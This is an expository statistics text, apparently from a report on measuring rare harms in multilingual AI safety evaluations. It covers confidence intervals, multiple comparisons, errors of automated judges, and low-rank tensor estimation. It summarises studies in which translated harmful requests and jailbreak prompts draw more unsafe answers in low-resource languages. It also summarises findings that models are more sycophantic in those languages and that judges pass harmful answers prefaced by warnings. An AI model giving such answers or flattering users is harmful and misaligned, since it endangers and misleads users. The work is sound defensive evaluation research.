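Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a much smaller test on a laptop. It used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, in English and in machine translations into five languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the requests, and a small classifier called Llama Guard labelled the answers. Gaikwad dropped 25 copyright requests because the model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so these requests measured ability more than safety.

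| Language | Unsafe answers | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 75 | 0% | 0% to 4.9% |
| Tagalog | 5 of 75 | 6.7% | 2.9% to 14.7% |
| Hindi | 7 of 75 | 9.3% | 4.6% to 18.0% |
| Yoruba | 7 of 75 | 9.3% | 4.6% to 18.0% |
| Bengali | 8 of 75 | 10.7% | 5.5% to 19.7% |
| Swahili | 8 of 75 | 10.7% | 5.5% to 19.7% |
| Five languages other than English | 35 of 375 | 9.3% | 6.8% to 12.7% |

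Chance is unlikely to explain the contrast between English and the other five languages taken together. Gaikwad calculates with Fisher's exact test that if 35 unsafe labels were distributed at random among the 450 answers, the probability that none would fall on the 75 English ones is 0.13%. The test treats the 375 translated prompts as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages. In the worst case, all five translations would fail on the same requests, and the 35 failures would carry only as much information as seven. If the English version and the translation were equally likely to be the one that failed, the probability that it would be the translation all seven times is 1 in 128, or 0.8%, so chance would still be an unlikely explanation.

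The ranking of the five languages is almost meaningless. If all five had a true rate of 9.3%, the highest and lowest counts from independent samples of 75 would typically differ by about six, and the observed difference is only three. These results are therefore not a good reason to decide that Swahili needs more safety work than Tagalog.

The significance tests don't account for labelling errors. A classifier that wrongly flagged 9% of safe answers in the five languages and none in English could produce the whole contrast even if every answer were safe. Gaikwad acknowledges that nobody checked for this, and that no Yoruba speaker verified the Yoruba labels. Gaikwad also argues that the rates are lower bounds, because machine translation loses the slang and local references that make some attacks work. This seems too confident, since mislabelled answers could have raised or lowered the rates.

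### Reading many cells at once

Even if all the cells in a table have the same true failure rate, some will look alarming and others perfectly safe. This would happen if each of the 80 prompt groups in the running example had 20 prompts and a true failure rate of 5%.

| Failures in 20 prompts | Observed rate | Expected number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 28.7 |
| 1 | 5% | 30.2 |
| 2 | 10% | 15.1 |
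| 3 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 4 or more | 20% or more | 1.3 |

About 29 groups would show no failures, and about one would show a rate of 20% or more. The combinations of language and topic do not differ in risk, but a heat map of this table would make some look safe and others dangerous.

Ordinary intervals don't prevent this mistake. A 95% interval misses the true rate 5% of the time, so an evaluator who computes 80 of them should expect about four misses. If the cells are independent, the probability that all 80 intervals contain their true rates is 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. The misses also tend to be in the cells that attract attention. The exact 95% interval for four failures in 20 prompts runs from 5.7% to 43.7%, which excludes the true rate of 5%.

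*Simultaneous intervals* are wide enough that all of them contain their true values at once in 95% of samples. The simplest method is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the allowed chance of error by the number of intervals. With 80 intervals, each is allowed an error chance of 0.05/80, or about 0.06%. For normal intervals, this raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 3.4. The exact interval for four failures in 20 then starts at 1.7%, so it no longer excludes the true rate. The method works even when the cells depend on each other, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

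The joint exercise covered ten languages, five categories and two models, which would make 100 cells if none were missing. The multiplier would then be 3.5, and the half-width for a category with 100 prompts would grow from 7 points to about 12. The largest differences, such as the 31 points in Swahili, would still stand out, but many of the smaller ones would not.

This protection makes real problems harder to find. If the evaluator in the running example looked only at unsafe medical advice in the Swahili medical group, two failures in 20 prompts would be enough for the exact interval to exclude the overall average of 0.2%, and 26% of samples have at least two. With a correction for 80 groups, it takes three failures, and only 8% of samples have that many. An evaluator with a specific reason to worry about Swahili medical prompts should therefore name that group before looking at the data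 and test it separately.

### Why the worst cell looks worse than it is

Picking out the group with the highest observed failure rate also tends to overstate how often that group fails. In the table of 80 groups above, the worst group's observed rate would average about 20%, four times the true rate. Each group's estimate is unbiased on its own, but the evaluator selects the worst one partly because of chance. With new prompts, that group would fail 5% of the time on average, so a developer who had tried a fix in the meantime might wrongly think it had worked.

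The same effect complicates the exercise's surprising privacy results, in which English trailed the best other language, because the best of nine languages is partly best by luck. Suppose all ten languages had the same true rate, equal to the model's overall average, and each had an independent set of 148 privacy prompts. The best of the other nine would then beat English by at least the observed 8 points about 14% of the time for Model A, and by at least the observed 14 points only about 2% of the time for Model B. The evidence that English is weaker is fairly convincing for Model B but doubtful for Model A taken alone. The exercise used translations of the same prompts, which probably makes both gaps somewhat less likely to be due to chance.

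The cleanest way to measure a suspicious cell is to test it again on new prompts and report only the new result. Combining the two samples would keep part of the selection bias, because the evaluator chose the cell based on the first sample.

### What an automated judge misses

Human annotation is slow, so most large evaluations use a model as a judge to label the outputs. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes noted that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until human experts reviewed them. The model judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages.

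Most often, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful details. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would require. The judge called this acceptable because of the warning, but the human annotator disagreed.

A disagreement rate doesn't show whether the judge misses harmful answers or flags safe ones. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of safe answers it flags. Japan's team published the counts needed to calculate both for 400 answers from each model.

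| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 37% |
| Acceptable answers flagged by the judge | 0 of 319 | 0 of 370 |
| Failure rate according to annotators | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Failure rate according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |

On Model 1, the judge agreed with the annotators about whether an answer was acceptable for 90% of answers, but it missed half of the failures. It produced no false positives, which may be partly because the annotators could see its verdicts before giving their own.

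Agreement becomes even less informative when harms are rare. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation in many languages, found that judges usually agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time. For a harm with a rate of 0.2%, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect annotator 99.8% of the time.

False positives are the bigger problem for rare harms, because there are so many safe answers to misjudge. Suppose a judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% for unsafe medical advice. It flags 36 of the 40 real cases in the log and about 200 of the 19,960 other outputs. About 85% of its 236 flags are therefore false, and the raw flag rate of 1.2% is about six times the true rate.

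The share of flags that are false varies widely between groups. Among 3,600 English general prompts, the judge would flag about 36 safe answers and only six or seven harmful ones. Among 20 Swahili medical prompts, it would flag 0.2 safe answers and 0.9 harmful ones on average. Ranking groups by their number of flags would put English general prompts far above Swahili medical prompts, even though harm is much more common in the Swahili group.

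### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, a standard formula corrects the flag rate. Flags come from harmful answers that the judge catches and from safe answers that it misjudges, so

flag rate = sensitivity × q + false-positive rate × (1 − q)

where q is the true failure rate. Solving for q gives

q = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

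*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In the example, the flag rate is 1.178%, so the corrected rate is (1.178 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.2%, which matches the true rate.

The correction is very sensitive to errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the evaluator assumed 1% and the real rate were 1.1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.31%, more than 50% above the true value. If the real rate were 0.8%, the estimate would be negative.

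The evaluator therefore needs the judge's error rates for each language. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate is 1% in English and 2% in Swahili, and the true failure rate is 0.2% in both. Correcting the Swahili flags with the English error rates would give an estimated failure rate of 1.3%, more than six times the true one. The evaluator would then report a serious gap between the languages that came entirely from the judge's errors.

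*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied the equivalent mistake in comparing models. The correction formula divides by sensitivity minus false-positive rate, which measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad. When this difference is small, the division magnifies every error in the other numbers. In the paper's biology example, the difference for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying shared error rates to such a pair can give high confidence that the better model is worse, as it did in one of the biology comparisons. In simulations with a weak judge, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison less accurate than the uncorrected one.

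There is fairly strong evidence that judges behave differently across languages. In the joint exercise, the judge raised no false alarms on the 800 Japanese answers, but Kenya's team found that it marked some safe Swahili answers as unacceptable. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* found lower and more variable agreement with humans in Igbo than in the other languages. Adding more judges may not help much, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found substantial disagreement between judges across languages, even though each was reasonably consistent with itself.

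Evaluators often don't check an LLM judge against human labels in the language being tested. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study of Arabic answers that didn't compare any of the judge's decisions with a human's, relying instead on the judge's 85% agreement with people on an English benchmark. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, recommends validating judges separately for each language and cultural context. This is good advice, but following it takes a lot of human labelling when harms are rare.

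With 1,000 human-checked safe answers in a language, the standard error of a 1% false-positive rate is about 0.3 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.2% failure rate being measured. Reducing the resulting error in the corrected rate to 0.05 points would take about 50,000 checked answers per language. It is much less work for people to read all 236 flagged outputs in the log and discard the false positives. If they make no mistakes, 36 real cases remain, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives the correct total of 40.

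The evaluator still has to know the judge's sensitivity, which requires people to find harmful answers that the judge missed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. This works well for common outcomes but not for rare ones. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a representative sample of 500 contains about five harmful ones, far too few to tell a sensitivity of 50% from one of 90%. Evaluators can add harmful answers from other tests to the sample, but the estimated sensitivity will be too high if those answers are more blatant than the ones the model gives in use.

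A clean result from a judge has little value without an estimate of the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that missed most defects in a commercial system, and concludes that a 0% flag rate can't place any limit on the true rate without independent human data. Suppose a judge flags none of the 20 Swahili medical answers. If it catches every harmful answer, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 14%, as calculated earlier. If it catches only 37% of them, as it did for Model 2 in Japanese, the limit rises to 38%.

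## How can cells share data when the table has low rank?

An evaluator who counts failures in the Swahili medical group uses only about 20 of the 20,000 outputs in the running log. But the log also contains about 1,980 medical prompts in other languages, 180 Swahili prompts on other subjects, and 39 other cases of unsafe medical advice. These outputs can narrow the error bar if the evaluator assumes something about how the labels combine.

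### Treating the labels as independent

The simplest assumption is that the three labels are independent, so that each cell's mass is the product of its margins:

P(category, language, outcome) = P(category) × P(language) × P(outcome)

The *rank* of a table, written R, is the smallest number of product-form tables that add up to it, so a product-form table has rank one.

If prompt category, language and harm type are independent, an evaluator can estimate a cell by multiplying the three observed shares. For unsafe medical advice on Swahili medical prompts, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.002, or 0.000002.

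This estimate has a small standard error because each of the three shares comes from a fairly large count. When relative errors are small, the relative error of a product is roughly the sum of its factors' relative errors. For example, if one share is 2% too high and another is 5% too high, the product is about 7% too high. Under independence the three errors are unrelated, so their relative variances (the squares of their relative standard errors) add up.

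| Quantity | Expected count | Relative variance | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | 2,000 | 0.0005 | 2% |
| Swahili prompts | 200 | 0.0050 | 7% |
| Unsafe medical advice | 40 | 0.0250 | 16% |
| Product of the three shares | | 0.0304 | 17% |

Direct counting gives a relative error of 100% for this cell. If the labels were independent, the cell would have only 0.04 expected failures, and counting would give a relative error of 500%. The evaluator would then need a log of about 16 million outputs to reduce the error to 17% by counting.

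### A cell that breaks the assumption

The Swahili medical cell has a true mass of 0.00005, so the product estimate is 25 times too low. The estimate's 95% interval runs from about 0.0000013 to 0.0000027, and the true value is 18 times the upper end. A developer with 1.2 billion outputs a week using this interval would expect between 1,600 and 3,200 weekly cases of unsafe advice to Swahili speakers with medical questions, but the real number is 60,000.

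More data doesn't help. A log 100 times as large would make the interval ten times narrower but leave it centred on 0.000002.

The interaction can't be detected from the totals either. Without it, the log would contain about 39 cases of unsafe medical advice instead of 40. The product estimate spreads the extra case over all 80 prompt groups in proportion to their traffic, so English general prompts get 18% of it and Swahili medical prompts, where it happened, get 0.1%. The estimate is therefore biased where a harm depends on a combination of labels, but it stays very close to the true values in most other cells.

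An evaluator could look for the interaction by checking whether the cell contains more failures than independence predicts. Independence predicts 0.04 failures, and the cell contains one on average. But the log has 34 other Swahili cells with the same prediction, one for each other pairing of the five harm types with the seven smaller prompt categories, and together they should contain about 1.4 failures by chance. One failure on a Swahili medical prompt therefore looks much like the chance failures in those cells.

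Mean squared error, the usual way to compare estimators, slightly favours the product estimate even here. The product estimate has a bias of 96% of the true mass and negligible variance, while counting has a standard error of 100% of the true mass. An evaluator who minimised mean squared error would therefore choose the method that reliably misses the problem. With two million outputs, counting would clearly be better, because its standard error would fall to 10% of the true mass while the product estimate's bias stayed at 96%.

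### Interactions in real safety data

Interactions between language and topic are sometimes small. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 38 languages on 33 topics. For each prompt, the researchers checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a fixed answer that agreed with the user or to one that didn't. Qwen 2.5 7B preferred the agreeing answer more often in languages nearly absent from its training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in well-resourced ones. The gap was 18.2 percentage points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. The researchers treat this as a safety failure, because the model is no more careful in those languages when the topic is safety-critical. But it also means an evaluator could predict the gap on safety-critical topics quite well from the gap on neutral ones. These figures are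 averages over several languages and topics, so they could hide a much larger gap in a single combination.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found larger interactions. It tested 61 model configurations on 315 jailbreaking prompts in ten languages. Its statistical model gives each prompt a difficulty, each language an overall effect, and each pair of prompt and language a deviation. Even after adjusting for the language's overall effect, the study found that 34% of the prompts were harder for models to handle safely in Swahili than in English. The figure was 44% for Javanese and 17% to 27% for the other seven languages.

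These deviations also improved predictions. Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the data and measured how often their model gave a safe response a higher probability of being safe than an unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5. The full model scored 0.94, and the model without the deviations scored 0.89.

Some of the deviations come from faulty prompts, such as a translation that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation overall. The deviations are for individual prompts, so some would cancel out when prompts are grouped into categories, but probably not all, because the largest were concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons.

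### Hidden types of output

A *latent-class model* allows for some interactions without treating every cell separately. It assumes that each output belongs to one of R hidden types, and that the labels are independent within each type. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, write the whole table as a weighted sum of R product-form tables. For three labels this is

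P(i, j, k) = Σᵣ wᵣ × aᵣ(i) × bᵣ(j) × cᵣ(k)

where the sum runs over types r = 1 to R, and

- wᵣ is the share of outputs that belong to type r
- aᵣ(i) is the share of type r with prompt category i
- bᵣ(j) is the share of type r in language j
- cᵣ(k) is the share of type r with outcome k.

With one type, this is the independence model. With two or more types, labels can be related across the whole table even though they are unrelated within each type. Suppose, in a separate example, that a model's safeguards are weak for 5% of its outputs, and that these come disproportionately from medical prompts and from Swahili prompts.

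| | Ordinary type | Weak-safeguard type | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Medical prompts | 8% | 48% | 10% |
| Swahili | 0.5% | 10.5% | 1% |
| Unsafe medical advice | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Mass of the Swahili medical cell for unsafe advice | 0.0000004 | 0.0000529 | 0.0000533 |

The last column has the same totals as the running example, and the cell has almost the same mass, about 27 times what independence predicts. But here the evaluator has much more relevant data. A log of 20,000 outputs would contain about 1,000 of the weak-safeguard type, including 21 cases of unsafe medical advice in various languages and categories. All of these cases give some information about the Swahili medical cell.

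The evaluator can't see which type an output belongs to, so software usually fits the model by repeating two steps until the estimates barely change. First, it uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that each output belongs to each type. For example, a Swahili medical prompt in the table above has an 87% chance of belonging to the weak-safeguard type. Second, it re-estimates the shares for each type, weighting every output by these probabilities.

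In this model, the failure rate of any prompt group is a weighted average of the types' failure rates. With the two types in the table, no group can have a rate of unsafe medical advice above 2.1%, whatever its language and subject. The 5% rate in the running example would require another type with a rate of at least 5%.

The running example is almost exactly the independent table with a second type added, which consists entirely of unsafe medical advice on Swahili medical prompts and has a weight of about 0.00005. The example is therefore very close to a table of rank two. However, the log contains only about one output of the second type. The evaluator would have to estimate the type's weight from that one output, so the relative error would be about 100%, the same as for direct counting.

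Low rank therefore helps with a rare cell only if the hidden type behind its failures also produces many outputs in other cells. If a model handles all kinds of risky requests badly in several languages, those cells can share data. A table can also have low rank when a failure is confined to one combination of labels, but then the other cells provide no information about that failure.

### How many types a table needs

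Allman and colleagues give a formula for the number of free parameters. The weights have to add up to one, so R types have R − 1 free weights. Within each type, the shares for a label also add up to one, so a label with 8 values has 7 free shares. For the running example this gives

(R − 1) + R × (7 + 9 + 5) = 22R − 1

| Model | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Independence (one type) | 21 |
| Two types | 43 |
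| Three types | 65 |
| Ten types | 219 |
| Twenty-two types | 483 |
| A separate mass for every cell | 479 |

With three types, the evaluator estimates 65 numbers instead of 479. The model no longer simplifies the table once there are 22 or more types, because it then has more parameters than the table.

Any table fits a latent-class model with enough types. In the running example, 48 types are always enough, one for each combination of prompt category and outcome, each with its own mix of languages. So the assumption is restrictive only if R, the number of types, is small. The evaluator has to choose an R large enough to avoid smoothing away a real interaction but small enough to avoid fitting noise. *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data* describes this choice as troublesome and points to a Bayesian method that learns the number of types from the data.

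The number of types depends more on how the interactions are arranged than on the size of the table. Johndrow, Bhattacharya and Dunson (2014), in *Tensor decompositions and sparse log-linear models*, proved upper limits on the rank of tables with few interactions, for models in which three labels interact only where each pair also interacts. If every interaction in such a table involves either medical prompts or Swahili, four types are enough, even with hundreds of other categories and languages. Splitting the outputs by whether the prompt is medical and whether it is in Swahili gives four groups, and the labels are independent within each group.

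If many languages interact with many categories, the limit rises quickly, and in the worst case it is no better than the limit that holds for any table. Low-rank methods would work poorly for a model with a different weak subject in each language.

The nearly equal gaps that Shah and colleagues found are a more favourable case. If the rate for each combination of language and topic is a number for the language plus a number for the topic, the table of rates has rank at most two, however many languages and topics it has.

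### Can the evaluator interpret the types?

It is tempting to give the fitted types names such as "weak safeguards" and treat them as explanations. This makes sense only if no other set of types produces the same table. Allman and colleagues note that two-way tables with two or more types never have a unique solution. Three-way tables usually do, apart from the order of the types. Their condition for this, which rests on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, is

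min(R, 8) + min(R, 10) + min(R, 6) ≥ 2R + 2

for a table with the dimensions of the running example. It holds for between 2 and 11 types. There are exceptions, such as two types with the same mix of languages, but they would have to match exactly.

This result assumes that the evaluator knows the true table and the number of types. With 200 failures in the log, quite different sets of types could fit about equally well. This ambiguity makes the names of the types unreliable, but it affects the cell estimates less, because sets of types that produce the same table give the same cell masses.

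### A looser kind of low rank

The latent-class formula is a CP decomposition in which no weight or share can be negative. It uses a single hidden type for all three labels, while a *Tucker decomposition* can give each label its own. For example, categories, languages and outcomes might each have three types, with a 3 × 3 × 3 table, called the core, showing how often each combination of types occurs. In the running example this would take 89 parameters, 26 for the core and 63 for the shares within types.

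A table with CP rank R has a Tucker rank of at most R along each axis, so the Tucker form is the looser assumption. Johndrow and colleagues show that it also works better when an evaluator adds labels, such as the user's age group or the model version. The CP rank can grow exponentially with the number of interacting labels. Their bound on the Tucker rank doesn't depend on the number of labels, although the core gets larger with each one. Tang and colleagues use both forms, assuming that the true table has the latent-class (CP) form and estimating it with a Tucker decomposition.

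### How much data a low-rank table takes

The worked examples above concern a single cell, but most of the theory uses the *ℓ1 error*, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all cells.

For a table with D cells and no assumed structure, the ℓ1 error of direct counting from n outputs is at most about √(D/n). A cell with probability P has an expected absolute error of at most √(P/n), and the sum of these bounds is largest when every cell has probability 1/D, which gives D × √(1/(Dn)) = √(D/n). For the running example's 480 cells and 20,000 outputs, the bound is 0.155. Chhor, Klopp and Tsybakov (2025), in *Generalized multi-view model*, proved that no other method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

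A low-rank table can be estimated from fewer samples than an unrestricted table of the same size. In *Linear-Sample Learning of Low-Rank Distributions*, Jain and Orlitsky (2020) study tables with d rows, d columns and rank R, and argue that any method needs on the order of Rd/ε² samples to reach an ℓ1 error of ε. A table with arbitrary values in R rows and zeros everywhere else has rank at most R, so they reason that estimating a low-rank table is at least as hard as estimating Rd unrelated cells.

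Jain and Orlitsky also give an algorithm that needs only about log²(R/ε) times as much data as this. It starts from the *singular value decomposition*, which breaks a table down into product-form patterns and orders them by size. Keeping the R largest patterns and discarding the rest as noise works badly when some rows have far more outputs than others, because the noise in a heavy row can look like a pattern. The algorithm therefore scales down the heavy rows and columns first, then removes a few rows that have too much influence on the result.

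For a table of 100 topics by 100 languages with rank 3 and a target ℓ1 error of 0.1, direct counting takes about 10,000/0.1², or one million outputs, ignoring constants. The low-rank minimum is about 300/0.1², or 30,000. The algorithm's guarantee includes a logarithmic factor that would be about 12 here, which would cancel a large part of the 33-fold saving.

Chhor and colleagues found gaps in the argument for the minimum. Jain and Orlitsky took it from earlier theorems that give a useful limit only for some combinations of rank, table size and sample size, and they didn't say which. Chhor and colleagues supply a proof without these restrictions. They also allow tables with unequal sides, such as one for the ten languages and 18 harm categories of the jailbreaking prompts that Zhang and colleagues used. If d is the longer side, the best possible ℓ1 error is on the order of

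√(Rd/n)

up to logarithmic factors.

Their estimator doesn't need to know the rank. It splits the data in half and uses the first half to sort rows and columns into groups with similar totals, which divides the table into blocks with fairly even noise. Within each block of the second half, it shrinks every pattern by a fixed threshold and drops those that reach zero. It then reassembles the blocks, replaces negative values with zero and rescales the table to sum to one. If the true table has high rank, the guarantee is no worse than for direct counting, apart from the logarithmic factor.

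The factor of (log n)^1.5 in the guarantee is large for tables of the size that safety evaluators use. For the 8 × 10 table of prompt categories and languages, with rank 3 and 20,000 outputs, √(Rd/n) is 0.039 and the rate for direct counting is 0.063. But the guaranteed rate is √(Rd/n) multiplied by (log n)^1.5, which is about 31 here, so the guarantee doesn't show any improvement over counting. The method did better than this in simulations by Chhor and colleagues, who used 100,000 observations and rank-one tables with sides from 10 to 1,600. The error of direct counting grew roughly in proportion to the side, while the error of their estimator grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the side.

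The threshold is a more serious concern for rare harms. In a table of ten languages by six outcomes with the totals of the running example, the published algorithm's threshold is more than ten times as large as any pattern in the harm cells, so the estimator would almost certainly set all of those patterns to zero. A smaller threshold would keep more of them, but the published guarantee would no longer apply.

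These results cover tables with two axes, but an evaluation by prompt category, language and outcome has three. Chhor and colleagues expected tables with more axes to require different tools, and all three later worked with Tang on an estimator for tables with three or more axes.

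## What is the smallest error any method can guarantee, and why does it depend on where the mass lies?

Any estimator can be accurate on a table that happens to suit it. A method that ignored the log and always reported a failure rate of 5% would be exactly right about unsafe advice on Swahili medical prompts and badly wrong about nearly every other cell. Statisticians therefore often judge a method by the table on which it does worst. Tang and colleagues apply this standard to tables with three or more axes and find that the smallest error a method can guarantee depends on how the evaluator measures error and, for one of the two usual measures, on how heavily the outputs are concentrated along particular lines of the table.

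### A game against the worst table

For any method of turning counts into estimates, the average error depends on the true table. The method's worst-case error is the largest average error it has on any table in an agreed class, such as all tables of rank R. The *minimax error* is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve, so no method can guarantee a smaller average error over the whole class.

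For a single failure rate estimated from 20 prompts, the smallest worst-case error can be calculated exactly. If the evaluator reports the observed share of failures, the error is largest when the true rate is 50%, where the standard error is 11.2 percentage points. The method with the smallest worst-case mean squared error adds about 2.2 imaginary failures and 2.2 imaginary successes before calculating the rate. Its root mean squared error is 9.1 points, whatever the true rate.

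That is a better guarantee, but an evaluator of rare harms wouldn't want it. At a true rate of 5%, counting has an error of only 4.9 points. After 20 prompts without a failure, the minimax method would report a failure rate of 9.1%. The method is less accurate on rare failures because it limits the error in the opponent's worst case, which is a common failure.

Nobody has an exact formula for the smallest error a method can guarantee on large low-rank tables, so theorists bound it from both sides. A lower bound shows that every method has at least a certain error on some table in the class. An upper bound shows that one method has at most a certain error on any table in the class. If the two bounds differ only by a constant factor, they establish the *minimax rate*, which is how the smallest guaranteed error changes with the size of the log and the rank and shape of the table.

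### Fibers and slices

Here is a small invented table with two languages, two prompt categories and two outcomes. Each entry is a cell mass.

| | Safe | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, general | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| English, medical | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Swahili, general | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Swahili, medical | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A *fiber* is the set of cells you get by fixing every label but one. For example, fixing "English" and "safe" leaves two cells, one for each prompt category, with a total mass of 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, the largest of the table's 12 fibers. Fixing the language and the category leaves the outcomes of one prompt group, so the mass of that fiber is the group's share of traffic.

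A *slice* is the set of all cells that share a given label. The Swahili slice contains four cells and has a mass of 0.25. The heaviest slice, safe outputs, has a mass of 0.90.

In the running example, the heaviest fiber consists of harmless English outputs across the eight prompt categories and has a mass of 0.594. The heaviest slice contains all harmless outputs and has a mass of 0.99.

A fiber's mass is useful because it measures the absolute amount of noise in that line of cells. The variance of a count is roughly equal to its expected value, so the variances along a fiber add up to about n times the fiber's mass.

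### Why multinomial noise is awkward

Standard methods for low-rank tables assume that every cell is equally noisy, but counts in common cells have much larger standard errors than counts in rare ones.

The fixed total also makes the counts *negatively dependent*. To see how strongly, take two cells with masses P and P′, and give each output a score of 1 or 0 for each cell. One output can't land in both, so the product of its two scores is always zero. The product of the average scores is PP′. The covariance for one output is therefore −PP′, and for n independent outputs it is

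covariance = −nPP′

Most pairs of cells are only weakly dependent. The cell for harmless English general outputs has a correlation of about −0.12 with harmless English medical outputs, and about −0.003 with unsafe advice on Swahili medical prompts. But a large table has many pairs, and a proof has to control all of them together.

Some other data don't have this problem. *Multivariate Poisson intensity estimation via low-rank tensor decomposition* (Xu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, 2026) fits low-rank models to events such as earthquakes, recorded by latitude, longitude, depth and magnitude. Its main theory uses a Poisson process, in which the total number of events is random and the counts in separate regions are independent. Chhor and colleagues used independent Poisson counts in place of multinomial ones in their two-way proof.

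Tang and colleagues instead work with the multinomial counts directly. They write the noise in the whole table as a sum of n tables, one for each output. The cells within each table are dependent, but the tables are independent, so they can apply existing bounds for sums of independent random matrices and for sums over pairs of them.

### The smallest Frobenius error

The *Frobenius error* is the square root of the sum of the squared cell errors. For direct counting, a cell's expected squared error is P(1 − P)/n. These add up to at most 1/n, so the Frobenius error is at most about 1/√n, however many cells the table has.

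A low-rank table allows a smaller error. If F is the mass of its heaviest fiber, the rank is fixed and the log is large enough, Tang and colleagues prove that their estimator has a Frobenius error of at most the order of

√(R × F / n)

up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can have a smaller worst-case error than this, apart from a constant, over tables with rank at most R and no fiber heavier than F.

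Suppose a table has 50 values on each axis, rank 4 and 200,000 outputs. If its mass is spread almost evenly, each fiber has a mass of about 1/2,500, and the formula gives an error of 0.00009. Direct counting gives 0.0022, about 25 times as much. If the heaviest fiber has a mass of 0.05, the formula gives 0.001, and the error from counting is only about twice as large. The difference disappears as R × F approaches one.

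For a table with three axes, the exact upper bound replaces R × F with the larger of R × F and R³ times the mass of the largest cell. This second term matters for small tables. The largest cell holds at least 1/p of the heaviest fiber's mass, where p is the length of the longest axis, so the cell term is always larger when R² exceeds p. This happens, for example, when the rank is 4 and the longest axis has ten languages. The two bounds still match if the rank is treated as a constant, but in such a table the gap between them could be substantial.

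### Tables that are hard to estimate

The proof of the lower bound shows why heavy fibers matter. It constructs a large family of tables so similar that no method can reliably identify the true one from the log.

Suppose each axis has 60 values, and the log has 20,000 outputs split evenly between two hidden types. Each type's outputs fall within a block of s values on every axis, and the two types' blocks don't overlap. Within a block the mass is spread evenly, except that along the first axis some values have slightly more than an equal share and others slightly less. The evaluator knows everything except which values have more and which have less.

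The evaluator can estimate the share of one position by pooling all the cells at that position within the block. With blocks of 10, each type's 10,000 outputs give 1,000 per position, so the relative error is about 1/√1,000, or 3.2%. The table compares this with blocks of 30, ignoring constant factors.

| | Blocks of 10 | Blocks of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with any mass | 2,000 | 54,000 |
| Mass of the heaviest fiber | 0.005 | 0.00056 |
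| Outputs per position | 1,000 | 333 |
| Relative error of a cell | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| Absolute error of a cell | 0.000016 | 0.000001 |
| Frobenius error | 0.00071 | 0.00024 |
| ℓ1 error | 0.032 | 0.055 |

The smaller blocks have nine times as much mass in their heaviest fibers and three times the Frobenius error, even though the evaluator knows each cell's mass to within a smaller percentage error. The Frobenius error is computed from squared errors, which gives large errors more weight. When the mass sits in few cells, the same percentage error is a larger absolute error in each of them, and the squares add up to more than they would if the mass were spread over many cells.

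The proof also has to cover methods more sophisticated than pooling. Each pattern of high and low positions is a different table, and the number of distinguishable patterns grows exponentially with R × s, the total number of uncertain positions. If δ is the relative size of the irregularities, n outputs provide at most on the order of nδ² information about the pattern. When δ is much smaller than √(Rs/n), this is too little to identify the pattern, and Fano's lemma then gives a minimum average error for every method.

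### Why the ℓ1 rate doesn't depend on fiber mass

Half of the ℓ1 error is the largest mistake an evaluator could make about the total mass of any set of cells.

In the hard tables, every cell is wrong by about the same percentage. Because the cell masses add up to one, the sum of the absolute errors is that percentage, whether the mass is in 2,000 cells or 54,000. Concentrating the mass in heavier fibers no longer helps the opponent, and in the comparison above it reduces the ℓ1 error because each position gets more data.

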